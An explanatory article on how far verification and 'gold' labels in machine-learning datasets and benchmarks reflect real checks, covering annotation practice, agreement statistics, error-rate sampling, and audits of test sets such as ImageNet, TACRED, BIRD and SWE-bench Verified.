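# Verification labels in machine learning datasets and documentation, and whether anything enforces them

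## What a verification label claims and what would enforce it

Machine-learning systems learn from large collections of examples, and researchers test them on examples held back from training. Most examples come with an answer, such as the name of an object in a photograph or the correct reply to a question. The answer that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model is the gold label. A verification label is any word, tag, score or badge suggesting that somebody has checked the thing it is attached to. Many datasets carry one, such as "human-verified", "expert-reviewed", "safe", "gold" itself, or the "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability. Models and the documents that companies publish with them carry verification labels too.

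Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs from the sharing site Flickr that Google annotated and released, has tens of millions of human-verified labels. One row of its label file reads:

`000026e7ee790996,verification,/m/07j7r,1`

Open Images documents the format in *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)*. The first field identifies the photograph, the third is a code for an object class, and the final 1 means that a person has confirmed the object is there. In the second field, "verification" refers to Google's in-house annotators, "crowdsource-verification" to people using a Google app, and "machine" to labels that a program generated.

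To judge how much to infer from a verification label, a reader would want to know who did the checking, against what standard, on which version of the image and with what error rate, and what would have happened if the check had failed. Most of the answers are in a long paper, not in the label's row in the dataset. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) explains that image classifiers proposed candidate labels and annotators then answered yes or no to each. A single in-house annotator decided the easy classes, three annotators voted on difficult ones such as ginger beer, and seven voted when the annotators were crowd workers. The row does not record how many people voted, when, or with what instructions.

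The Open Images overview of version 6 says that verification "practically eliminates false positives", though some objects may go unlabelled, but it gives no error rate for the verified labels. Kuznetsova and colleagues did measure errors in the boxes that annotators drew around objects. An expert examined more than 26,000 boxes in 150 classes and found that 1.1% had the wrong class. The error rate was 86% for boxes labelled "bidet", most of which showed toilets, and 55% for boxes labelled "cello", where most of the errors were violins. Annotators drew boxes only for classes that a person had already confirmed in the image, so many of the human-verified "bidet" labels were probably wrong too.

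Describing what went wrong in a case like the bidets requires two more terms. The implied check is the check a reasonable reader assumes the label stands for. Enforcement is any process that withholds or removes the label when that check is missing or fails. Open Images has some enforcement, since when the annotators vote no, the final digit becomes 0 and the row becomes a verified absence. The word "verification" has less enforcement. It is plain text in a comma-separated file, and it stays there no matter how poor the vote was or who copies the file.

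### Five ways a label and its check come apart

Sometimes a value that looks like a verification label doesn't reflect any check. In Open Images, the label file and the box files both have a column called Confidence. A 1 in the label file records a human decision, but the documentation describes the 1 in the box files as "a dummy value, always 1". This does little harm here, since people drew or approved the boxes anyway, but a user who merges the two files gets millions of values that look like confirmations but record nothing.

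More often, someone did check, but the check was weaker than the label suggests. In Open Images, "human-verified" means that annotators answered questions about particular objects, though a reader might think they listed everything in the picture. When two experts searched 100 of the photographs for objects in the 600 classes that have bounding boxes, they found that the labels covered only 43% of those objects, or 59% after leaving out objects that were tiny or mostly hidden.

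A check may also cover only a sample. In *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which describes a dataset for teaching robots to handle objects, "human verification" means that annotators inspect selected demonstrations, chiefly those that automatic tests flag or that an AI labelled with low confidence. An unflagged demonstration can presumably pass without human inspection. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark about checking claims made in peer reviews, uses the label more carefully, applying "Human-Verified" only to a subset of 300 claims, 37.5% of the whole.

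A verification label can also become misleading when the dataset or its use changes. Open Images offers reduced copies of its photographs, but according to its documentation their contents and resolution may differ from day to day. The annotations change too. The test set grew from 625,282 boxes in version 4 to 937,327 in version 5, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Using the labels for a different purpose can cause similar problems even if the files stay the same. Kuznetsova and colleagues know their labels are incomplete, so they do not penalise a classifier for naming an object that nobody had checked for. Someone who reuses the labels as a full inventory will mark correct answers as mistakes.

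Finally, people copy labels onto examples that nobody checked. A well-documented case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For *XNLI*, Conneau and colleagues (2018) had English sentence pairs translated into other languages and kept the English gold labels. To test whether the labels were still correct after translation, they asked two bilingual annotators to relabel 100 pairs in English and 100 in French. The annotators recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so translation appeared to have changed few labels.

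*KorNLI and KorSTS* (2020) also copied the English labels onto Korean translations, citing the French result in support, but conceded that a copied label "might no longer be 'gold'". In one pair, the English "sir" became a Korean word that fits either sex, so a second sentence about "the man" no longer followed from the first. For *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024), native speakers relabelled 200 XNLI pairs in each of three languages. They matched the inherited label 90.5% of the time in English, but only 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu, a gap that the French check could not have revealed. When the pairs were newly translated with Google Translate, agreement rose to 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu, which suggests that the problem was the quality of XNLI's human translations rather than anything peculiar to the two languages.

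### Agreement between reviewers

Dataset makers often support a verification label with an agreement figure, which is how often independent annotators give the same answer. The raw percentage can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 items and each mark five as unsafe, with no overlap. Their agreement is 90% because they both called the other 90 items safe, even though they didn't agree on any unsafe item.

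Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer says "safe" 95% of the time and "unsafe" 5% of the time. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and both say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, which makes chance agreement 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, so these reviewers agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

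Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, regard kappa's correction for chance agreement as essential because it takes account of how hard the classification is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through the same table of 90, 5, 5 and 0 and treat the low value as a paradox. They prefer the B-statistic, which is 0.895 for these reviewers. In another of their tables, each reviewer marks ten items, and five of those items are the same. Raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa rises to 0.44, so a few items can change kappa substantially. For a safety label, kappa seems the better guide, because the review is meant to find the rare unsafe items.

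Even a high kappa shows only that annotators are consistent. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, stress that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for good labels, and that the cutoffs for calling a value "substantial" or "almost perfect" have no theoretical foundation. Kuznetsova and colleagues attribute the bidet errors to cultural differences, so a second annotator from the same place might well have agreed with the first.

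### Error rates from samples

An audit re-examines labelled items to estimate how many are wrong, usually by checking a sample. If an auditor draws 50 items at random and finds one error, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Any rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the sample. If the true rate were at the upper end, a sample of 50 would contain at most one error only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, the sample would contain at least one error only 2.5% of the time.

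A sample of 50 labels with no errors is still consistent with a true error rate of about 6%. If a share *p* of all labels is wrong, the chance of drawing 50 without an error is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches about 5.8%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate at this 5% threshold is three divided by the number of labels checked, so an auditor needs about 300 labels without an error to rule out a rate above 1%.

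The standard textbook range, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, fails for samples this small. One error in 50 gives a range from about −2% to 6%, and no errors gives a range of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about test scores for language models. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a large number of independent items, but many AI tests are small and have related questions.

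Klie and colleagues advise inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 456 estimates it to within about two percentage points. The French check on XNLI used only 100 pairs in each language, so its scores of 85% and 83% are compatible with a real loss of ten points.

Klie and colleagues use TACRED, a dataset for training programs to extract relations from text, as a cautionary example. Its makers inspected 300 random items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had the whole dataset relabelled and put the rate at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite this as a reason to use larger samples, but sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap, because the exact confidence interval for 20 errors in 300 ends near 10%. The two teams more likely applied different standards, since Stoica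 and colleagues note that the original inspectors judged each item against what they themselves considered correct. A larger sample would then have given the first team a more precise estimate of the same low rate. Between the two studies, another group found more than half the labels wrong in a small sample, but the sample was not random and so could not represent the whole dataset.

### Errors and ambiguous items

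Differences in standards matter most where the right answer is in doubt. A label error is a gold label that is wrong under the dataset's own instructions, such as a toilet labelled "bidet". An item is ambiguous if a careful annotator could defend more than one answer. The expert who examined the Open Images boxes also faulted 35% of those for coffee tables, but Kuznetsova and colleagues call that class ambiguous because the annotators had boxed other kinds of table, which are hard to distinguish from coffee tables.

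The error rate an auditor reports can depend heavily on how they count ambiguous labels. In one contest, ten participants searched Open Images for machine-generated labels that were probably wrong. Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, had large groups of raters judge the resulting 10,668 image-label pairs, with at least 19 ratings for each pair. The raters gave a clear yes to 4,300 pairs and a clear no to 2,264, while the other 4,104 stayed ambiguous. An auditor who counted only the clear noes as errors would report an error rate of 21%, and one who also counted the ambiguous pairs would report 60%. Neither figure is an estimate for Open Images as a whole, because the participants were looking for likely errors. The results also varied by class. Of 877 pairs labelled "chopsticks", 702 were plainly wrong, whereas about half of the 2,781 "bird" pairs were ambiguous.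 Parrish and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to how an image depicts a thing, the raters' backgrounds and the wording of the task.

Annotation errors are hard to separate from plausible variation in practice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that annotators were roughly nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items, but it counts any departure from a shared consensus as a mislabel and measures ambiguity from the same annotations, so part of the link results from how the two were measured. *VariErr NLI* (2024) provides a dataset for separating errors from plausible variation, with several annotators per item and the two marked separately, but acknowledges that little is known about the boundary between them.

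### Documents, digests and signatures

Several kinds of record can connect a label to its check. A datasheet describes how a dataset's makers collected and labelled it and what they intended it for. A model card covers a model's training, test results, uses and limits. Both depend on the author being candid and the reader opening them. *HiFi-UMI* describes a record for each sample that stores the source of the annotation, the review status, any reason for rejection and the history of corrections. With such a record, a reader could answer most of the questions that the Open Images row leaves open.

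A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Open Images publishes an MD5 digest for each original photograph, so a user can confirm that a downloaded original is the file Google catalogued. MD5 is good enough for detecting accidental changes, but engineers now prefer stronger functions for detecting deliberate tampering, because people have learned to make two different files with the same MD5 value. The digest doesn't cover the photograph's label, and it can't verify the reduced-size copies, which change.

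To create a digital signature, the signer combines the file's digest with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about a file or a process, tied to a digest, such as a statement that three annotators reviewed this image under these instructions on this date. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false, and the annotators may have labeled the image wrongly. A signed record enforces nothing unless a publisher, a hosting site or a program that loads the data checks it and refuses to call an item "verified" when the record is missing, doesn't match the file or shows a failed check.

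## "Gold" labels: what 591 dataset papers say about their checks

Gold labels rarely come with signed records, so anyone who wants to know who decided them, and how, usually has to read the paper that introduced the dataset. Klie and colleagues went through 591 such papers, all on text datasets, and noted what the authors reported about quality control.

The 591 papers came from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers listed machine-learning datasets. All were chosen from leading venues in computational linguistics, so they had passed peer review. Of these, 277 reported no human annotation, because their labels came from existing sources or were produced by a program. In 16 more, people checked labels that a program had made. People wrote or labelled the data in the other 298.

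The first author, Jan-Christoph Klie, did all the annotation for the study, which took more than 100 hours. After a pilot, Klie annotated every paper while adding to the list of categories, went through them all again with the finished list, and then validated the results with some automatic checks. Because there was only one annotator, the study has no agreement figure for its own labels. The paper acknowledges that this is not ideal and recommends using several annotators in future.

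Klie also graded each paper that used human annotators. An "excellent" paper reported most of the following: annotating in rounds with corrections in between, training the annotators, measuring both agreement and the error rate, validating extensively, and inspecting the data throughout. A "sufficient" paper reported some of these, including at least some validation and manual inspection. A "subpar" paper reported no quality control beyond, at most, combining several people's answers. About 25% of the papers were excellent, 45% sufficient and 30% subpar. Klie acknowledges that the line between the top two grades is fluid but considers "subpar" fairly objective, and gave the better grade when in doubt.

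### What the authors reported

About 41% of the papers with human annotation describe a validation step, in which experts or the annotators themselves check finished labels. Agreement figures are more common, at 52%, and error rates are much rarer, at 18%. So the evidence authors most often give for a gold label measures how consistent the annotators were, not whether they were right.

Where authors estimated an error rate, the mean was 8.27% and the median was 6%, or about one wrong label in 17. These errors remained after the authors had finished the dataset and settled any disagreements.

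When several annotators label the same item, someone has to turn their answers into one gold label, a process known as adjudication. For 46% of the labelling datasets where this applied, the paper did not make clear how disagreements were settled. Another 34% used a majority vote, and in 14% a person decided. Only two papers used statistical models that give more weight to reliable annotators. A majority vote produces the same gold label whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one, which is one reason to publish the individual answers too, as Klie and colleagues advise.

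Datasets with automatic labels had far less human checking. Of the 293 such datasets, only 16 (about 5%) had papers reporting that people validated the program's output. Ten of those papers gave an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6% with a median of 8.55%. That median is not dramatically worse than the figure for human annotation, but it comes from the few teams that checked, so it is weak evidence about the other 277 datasets.

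### Small samples and bare numbers

Even the reported error rates are often weak evidence. Of the 80 that Klie and colleagues collected, 64 came from a sample, and the median sample was 200 items. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many used a round number. With 200 items, an estimate of 6% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%.

Agreement figures have the same problem. Of 288 values, 91 come from only part of the dataset, and 26 of those come from 100 items or fewer. No paper gave a confidence interval for agreement.

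Interpreting the agreement values was a bigger weakness. In 52% of cases, papers reported the value without interpreting it. In another 27% they used their own adjective, such as "high" or "fair", and sometimes described values below 0.3 as reasonable. They cited a published scale in 16% of cases and compared the value with an earlier dataset in 5%. The scales were not much help either. A popular 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch labels a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". Its cutoffs assume two categories, but papers applied them to tasks with more categories and to agreement measures other than the one they were written for.

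For *Metag* (2026), a dataset about reviewing scientific papers, two annotators matched action items with changes in a manuscript. They chose exactly the same set of changes only 37% of the time. On the simpler question of whether an action item matched any change at all, kappa was 0.369, which the paper describes as fair agreement. The makers then kept only the changes that both annotators had picked. This probably removed many false matches, but it also removed every true match that only one annotator found. Kappa was calculated before this filtering, so it doesn't describe the labels that users receive.

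### Checks that nobody reported

Klie and colleagues' results can also be read more favourably. About 70% of the papers with human annotators earned one of the top two grades, and some teams may have run checks they didn't report. Klie and colleagues suspect, for example, that many more teams trained their annotators than the 18% who mention it. Some teams may have thought a pilot study too ordinary to write down. On this reading, at least 41% of teams validated their labels.

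Other evidence is scarce. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports a search of four large collections of computing papers for work on annotation quality. The search found many recommended practices and surveys of current practice, but few descriptions of the decisions annotation teams make as they work.

The sample, however, probably makes the field look better than it is. It leaves out workshop papers, rejected papers and datasets that never had a paper, and it favours recent and popular datasets. To check the coverage, Klie and colleagues took 500 random papers from 2013 to 2022 and listed the 622 datasets those papers used or introduced. Papers With Code covered only 27% of them. Klie and colleagues call their statistics an optimistic estimate.

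These two biases have opposite effects, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. An unreported check may have improved the labels, but it does little to help readers decide whether to trust a dataset, because they can't distinguish it from one that nobody checked.

### When researchers label data for their own models

Many gold labels never become part of a well-known dataset. To sort tweets or medical scans, a researcher labels some examples, trains a model on them and publishes the result. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined 164 papers of this kind. All of them used Twitter data, and most came from a preprint server. Five students read each paper independently, the team discussed their disagreements, and at least two members later re-examined every paper.

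In 74 of the papers the researchers had created new human labels. Of these:

- 24% gave no information about who did the labelling.
- 45% did not specify how many annotators there were.
- 46% left it unclear whether more than one person had labelled any item.
- 85% included no details of annotator training.

When the researchers did state that annotators had overlapped, they usually measured agreement, in 26 of 37 cases.

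A second study, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), covered more fields and found less documentation of labelling. It took a random sample of 200 papers from the life sciences, the physical sciences, and the social sciences and humanities, all published between 2013 and 2018. Only 45 involved new human labels. Of those, 42% gave no information about who made the labels, and 69% gave none about whether several people had labelled the same items. Six papers reported that more than one person labelled every item, and three of those six included an agreement figure. With only 45 papers, the percentages are rough. The 42% could plausibly be anything from 28% to 58%, though even 28% would be a large share.

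Geiger and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a measure of rigour. Researchers in a field where careful labelling is routine may not bother to mention it, so the most careful fields could even report the least. But a missing agreement figure may also hide poor agreement. Before discussing their differences, the team's own readers had all given the same answer on only 48% of questions, on average, and the team admits it "felt the temptation" to leave such figures out. Researchers with poor agreement have more reason to omit it than those with good agreement, and if many do, the published figures will look better than the unpublished ones.

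### Newer counts

Some of this no longer holds for computational linguistics. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors described how they recruited annotators in 90% of the tasks and what expertise the annotators had in 87%. They reported training in only 19%, almost the same as the 18% in Klie and colleagues' older sample, and released usable guidelines in 34%. They also often left out agreement values and adjudication. Because the papers came from a keyword search for terms such as "human annotation", the rates may again make reporting look somewhat better than it is.

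Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested the language model against their own "gold standard", made from 41 papers. Before any discussion, their human annotators reached an agreement of 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, which the paper calls "commonly regarded as decent". Krippendorff advised treating labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. Neither judgment is strong evidence about the labels' quality, because the cutoffs are arbitrary and very rare categories pulled the average down. The annotators then discussed every disagreement and brought in a third person where necessary, which justifies calling the result gold better than the 0.585 does.

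Human evaluation of model output is increasingly important for testing language models, but papers that use it report considerably less than dataset papers do. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had evaluated long texts written by models. It looked for 20 details in each paper and gave credit for any information at all. The median paper contained seven. Agreement figures appeared in 46% of the papers, an account of how the researchers resolved disagreements in about 30%, and a procedure for ensuring annotation quality in 22%. The median sample was 170 items, and no paper used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many items a study needs.

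About half of these papers also used a language model as a judge. Researchers increasingly test such judges against human ratings, so poor ratings can mislead anyone who later trusts the judge. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human ratings to test a judge.

Neither of the 2026 studies counts how many authors measured an error rate. Klie and colleagues' 18% is still the figure to use for that, though the papers they reviewed date from 2022 or earlier.

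### Checklists and peer review

Peer review is usually the closest thing to enforcement for a gold label, and it is evidently not strict, since all the papers that Klie graded as subpar had passed it at leading venues.

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs many of the field's main conferences, introduced one that asks authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each annotation task by the share of relevant details its authors reported, and compared scores from before and after the checklist. Scores had been rising since 2018, rose modestly in 2022, and then grew more slowly than before, so the checklist had no clear effect. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

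One likely weakness is that authors fill in these checklists themselves and, as Mei and colleagues point out, reviewers rarely check the answers. Even careful authors can miss mistakes. The sample paragraph that Mei and colleagues offer as a template for good reporting gives their annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51.

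Medicine has had a similar experience with PRISMA, a 27-item checklist that many journals require for reviews of research. Geiger and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies of its use that found reporting improved after the checklist's release in 2009. But for nine of the items, fewer than 67% of papers included the information, and papers whose authors claimed to follow the checklist also had gaps.

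### What a reader can take "gold" to mean

If a paper doesn't mention checking, "gold" means only that the dataset's makers chose to treat the answer as correct. It might be one student's opinion or a judgment that five specialists agreed on.

Some papers make the word "gold" much more informative. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark on the logical quality of long research reports, had three annotators compare each pair of reports under the same rubric. The majority vote set the label, and an expert re-examined any item that was ambiguous or on which all three disagreed. A reader knows whose judgment each gold label records and could in principle repeat the process.

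Only an audit can show how often such judgments are wrong, and most authors don't report one. A reader who still needs a number could start from the median of 6%. The rate for a typical dataset is probably higher, because teams that measure their errors are likely to be more careful, and they mostly checked their own work.

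## Published test sets checked again, from ImageNet to automated audits

When a gold label in a test set is wrong, a model's correct answer is scored as a mistake. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten popular datasets of images, text and sound and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet, a photograph collection long used to compare image classifiers.

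A program flagged suspicious labels and people checked only those, because checking every item by hand would have been far too expensive. For ImageNet, people checked 5,440 of 50,000 images. The human checking for the whole study cost about $1,600.

### How confident learning picks suspects

The program used a method called confident learning, which compares each given label with the predictions of a classifier. It has four steps:

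1. **Predict out of sample.** For each item, a classifier that has not trained on that item's label estimates the probability of every class. Otherwise it might just have memorised the label. The usual way is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "toilet" is the average probability of "toilet" among all the items labelled "toilet".
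3. **Count given labels against likely labels.** An item counts as a likely toilet if its probability for "toilet" reaches the threshold. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, the most probable one wins. If it reaches none, the item stays out of the count.
4. **Rank the suspects.** The counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The program then flags that many items, starting with those where the given label looks least probable compared with the best alternative.

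Suppose a dataset has six photographs, three labelled "bidet" and three labelled "toilet":

| Photo | Given label | Probability of bidet | Probability of toilet | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bidet | 0.90 | 0.10 | bidet |
| B | bidet | 0.80 | 0.20 | bidet |
| C | bidet | 0.10 | 0.90 | toilet |
| D | toilet | 0.10 | 0.90 | toilet |
| E | toilet | 0.25 | 0.75 | toilet |
| F | toilet | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither |

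The threshold for "bidet" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.60, and the threshold for "toilet" is (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.70. Photo C is well above the "toilet" threshold, so it counts as a toilet with the wrong label. The classifier also rates "bidet" as more likely for photo F, but 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.60. A simpler rule that flagged every disagreement between the classifier and the label would have flagged F too.

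The count matrix is:

| | Likely bidet | Likely toilet |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled bidet | 2 | 1 |
| Labelled toilet | 0 | 2 |

Because F is missing, the second row adds up to two rather than three. The method scales each row up to the true number of items with that label, which turns the 2 into a 3. One item in six now lies off the diagonal, so the program flags one suspect. It picks C, because the given label's probability minus the alternative's is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, the lowest of the six.

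The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the class and not on the individual item. It also wrongly flags correctly labelled examples that look unusual, such as a photograph labelled as an airplane that showed a runway from inside the cockpit.

### What people confirmed

Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect to five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who could choose the given label, the program's alternative, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a random sample of the suspects.

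| Test set | Contents | Suspects checked | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
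| 20 Newsgroups | online posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspects, though this ranged from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet.

These error rates include many ambiguous items. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, 597 were images that a majority of workers thought showed both objects, and another 598 had no majority for any answer. For the other 1,721, or 3.4% of the test set, most workers chose the alternative label or "neither". Workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 IMDB errors. The IMDB labels came from the reviewers' own star ratings, so many of these are probably just unclear reviews.

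But the program missed many problems. Experts examined 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that it had not flagged, one from each class, and found a problem with 16% of the labels. That would put ImageNet's error rate near 20%, not 6%. More than half of those problems were again images showing two objects. Without them, the estimated rate would be roughly 9%.

Re-annotation of language datasets has sometimes found much higher rates, such as the 23.9% for TACRED. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report an extreme case from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They reviewed 600 training examples and changed 372 (62%), with one author proposing each correction and another checking it. A company called Arcwise had corrected 161 of the 498 questions (32%) in a separate BIRD test set.

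### Finding bad questions from models' answers

Auditors of language-model benchmarks can also use the answers that dozens of models have already given to the same questions. Models that do well overall should usually do better on a sound question than weak models. If the weak models do better, the question may be flawed or its gold label wrong.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the test reveals about a model's ability, models that get one question right should not tend to get the others wrong. They checked each question with tetrachoric correlation, a statistic for pairs of yes-or-no results, and ranked the questions with the lowest values as most suspicious. A negative value does not prove an error, because it can also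 mean that the benchmark tests several different skills.

Specialists, including two medical professionals for the medical tests and a native speaker for a Thai exam, then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. They confirmed flaws in at most 42 of the 50 (84%) in any one benchmark. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), the university's news article on the work, gives this maximum as the precision across all nine. It also states that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid, but the paper's 5% refers to the questions in a single benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

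Some of the flaws were in the answer options or the grading rather than the gold labels. In the Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option. In GSM8K, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The reviewers found problems with about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, nearly all of them grading problems of this kind.

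Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more detailed statistical model on answers from 114 AI models to seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. In the version they used, the probability that a model's answer matches the gold label is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c is roughly the chance of a lucky guess, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able model matches the gold label.

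For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the gold label is wrong, weak models may match it by luck, but the stronger a model is, the less often it will match it. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 explained the answers better.

This flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those analysed. The rate was below 1% in most of the mathematics sets but 32% in one part of RM-Bench, a test for models that judge other models' answers. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective. Leaving out subjective items, it classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious as mislabelled. Both of these figures rely on GPT-5.4's judgement, but Land and Bikel also reviewed the top items by hand. They found that the model sometimes endorsed a gold label when "subjective" would have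 been fairer.

They also inspected 27 questions on which every general-purpose model had disagreed with the gold label. They judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste.

People checked RM-Bench's chat questions, but the check covered too little. RM-Bench took a good answer, had a model add factual errors to a copy, and had people verify the pair. The benchmark also uses shortened versions of the good answers, and some of these are useless. One prompt asks for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The "correct" response only restates the task, while the "wrong" one contains a working program. Even if the short versions are meant to test whether judges prefer long answers to accurate ones, this pair can't test that, because the short answer doesn't do the task.

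### Agents that inspect whole benchmarks

In many newer benchmarks, a model works inside a computer environment, where a wrong gold label is only one possible fault. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, that reads a task's instructions, files and grading code and reports any problems. They used it to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

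In 25.7% of tasks, the agent reported at least one "major" issue, a category meant for problems that make a task unsolvable. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment. These figures include vague instructions, missing software and unfair grading, so they aren't comparable with the 3.3% from 2021 or the 6.49% that an earlier re-annotation found in the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

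People reviewed 56 of the major issues, drawn from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Because the sample is small, the true rate of full confirmation could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. If 73% held for every benchmark, the share of tasks with a real major issue would be closer to 19% than 26%, not counting issues the agent missed. The agent fully matched only 14 of the 21 problems for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently proposed fixes.

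The agent's findings also depend on the material it is given. When Wang and colleagues gave it recordings of models attempting the tasks, it found more major issues. It had rated only about half of these as major when it read the task files alone.

Dropping the flagged tasks changed some model rankings and raised average scores by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, partly because of faulty grading. The higher scores are weak evidence that the tasks were broken, because removing any set of difficult tasks would raise scores. The matches with the maintainers' own fixes are stronger evidence.

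### When rankings survive and when they flip

A common reply to such audits is that label errors hurt all models equally, so they lower the scores but leave the ranking intact. A little algebra shows when that is true. If a share *w* of the gold labels is wrong, then

measured lead = (1 − *w*) × lead on sound items + *w* × lead in matching wrong labels

If two models match the wrong labels equally often, the second term is zero and the better model still scores higher. If 5% of labels are wrong and one model scores two percentage points higher on the correctly labeled items, the other would have to match the wrong labels 38 percentage points more often to tie.

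The ImageNet results mostly support the reply. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image classifiers before and after correcting the labels and found the order largely unchanged. The top model, NASNet-large, matched the wrong labels 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the small ResNet-18. But the mislabeled images made up only about 3% of the test set, so this difference accounted for around 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on the full set.

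On those images alone, the corrected labels almost reversed the ranking. ResNet-18 rose from last place to first, and NASNet-large fell from first to 29th. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. That may be part of the explanation, but the corrected labels were predictions from a mid-sized classifier, ResNet-50, that the workers had accepted, so models that tend to make similar predictions had an advantage. Size can't be the whole explanation, because one published version of ResNet-50 came second and another came 28th.

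The paper's best-known warning is that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of such mislabelled images rose by six points, to about 9%. That figure looks much too low. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images, but ResNet-50 normally leads by about six points on ImageNet as a whole. By the formula above, the two would be equally accurate only if around 40% of the images were mislabelled.

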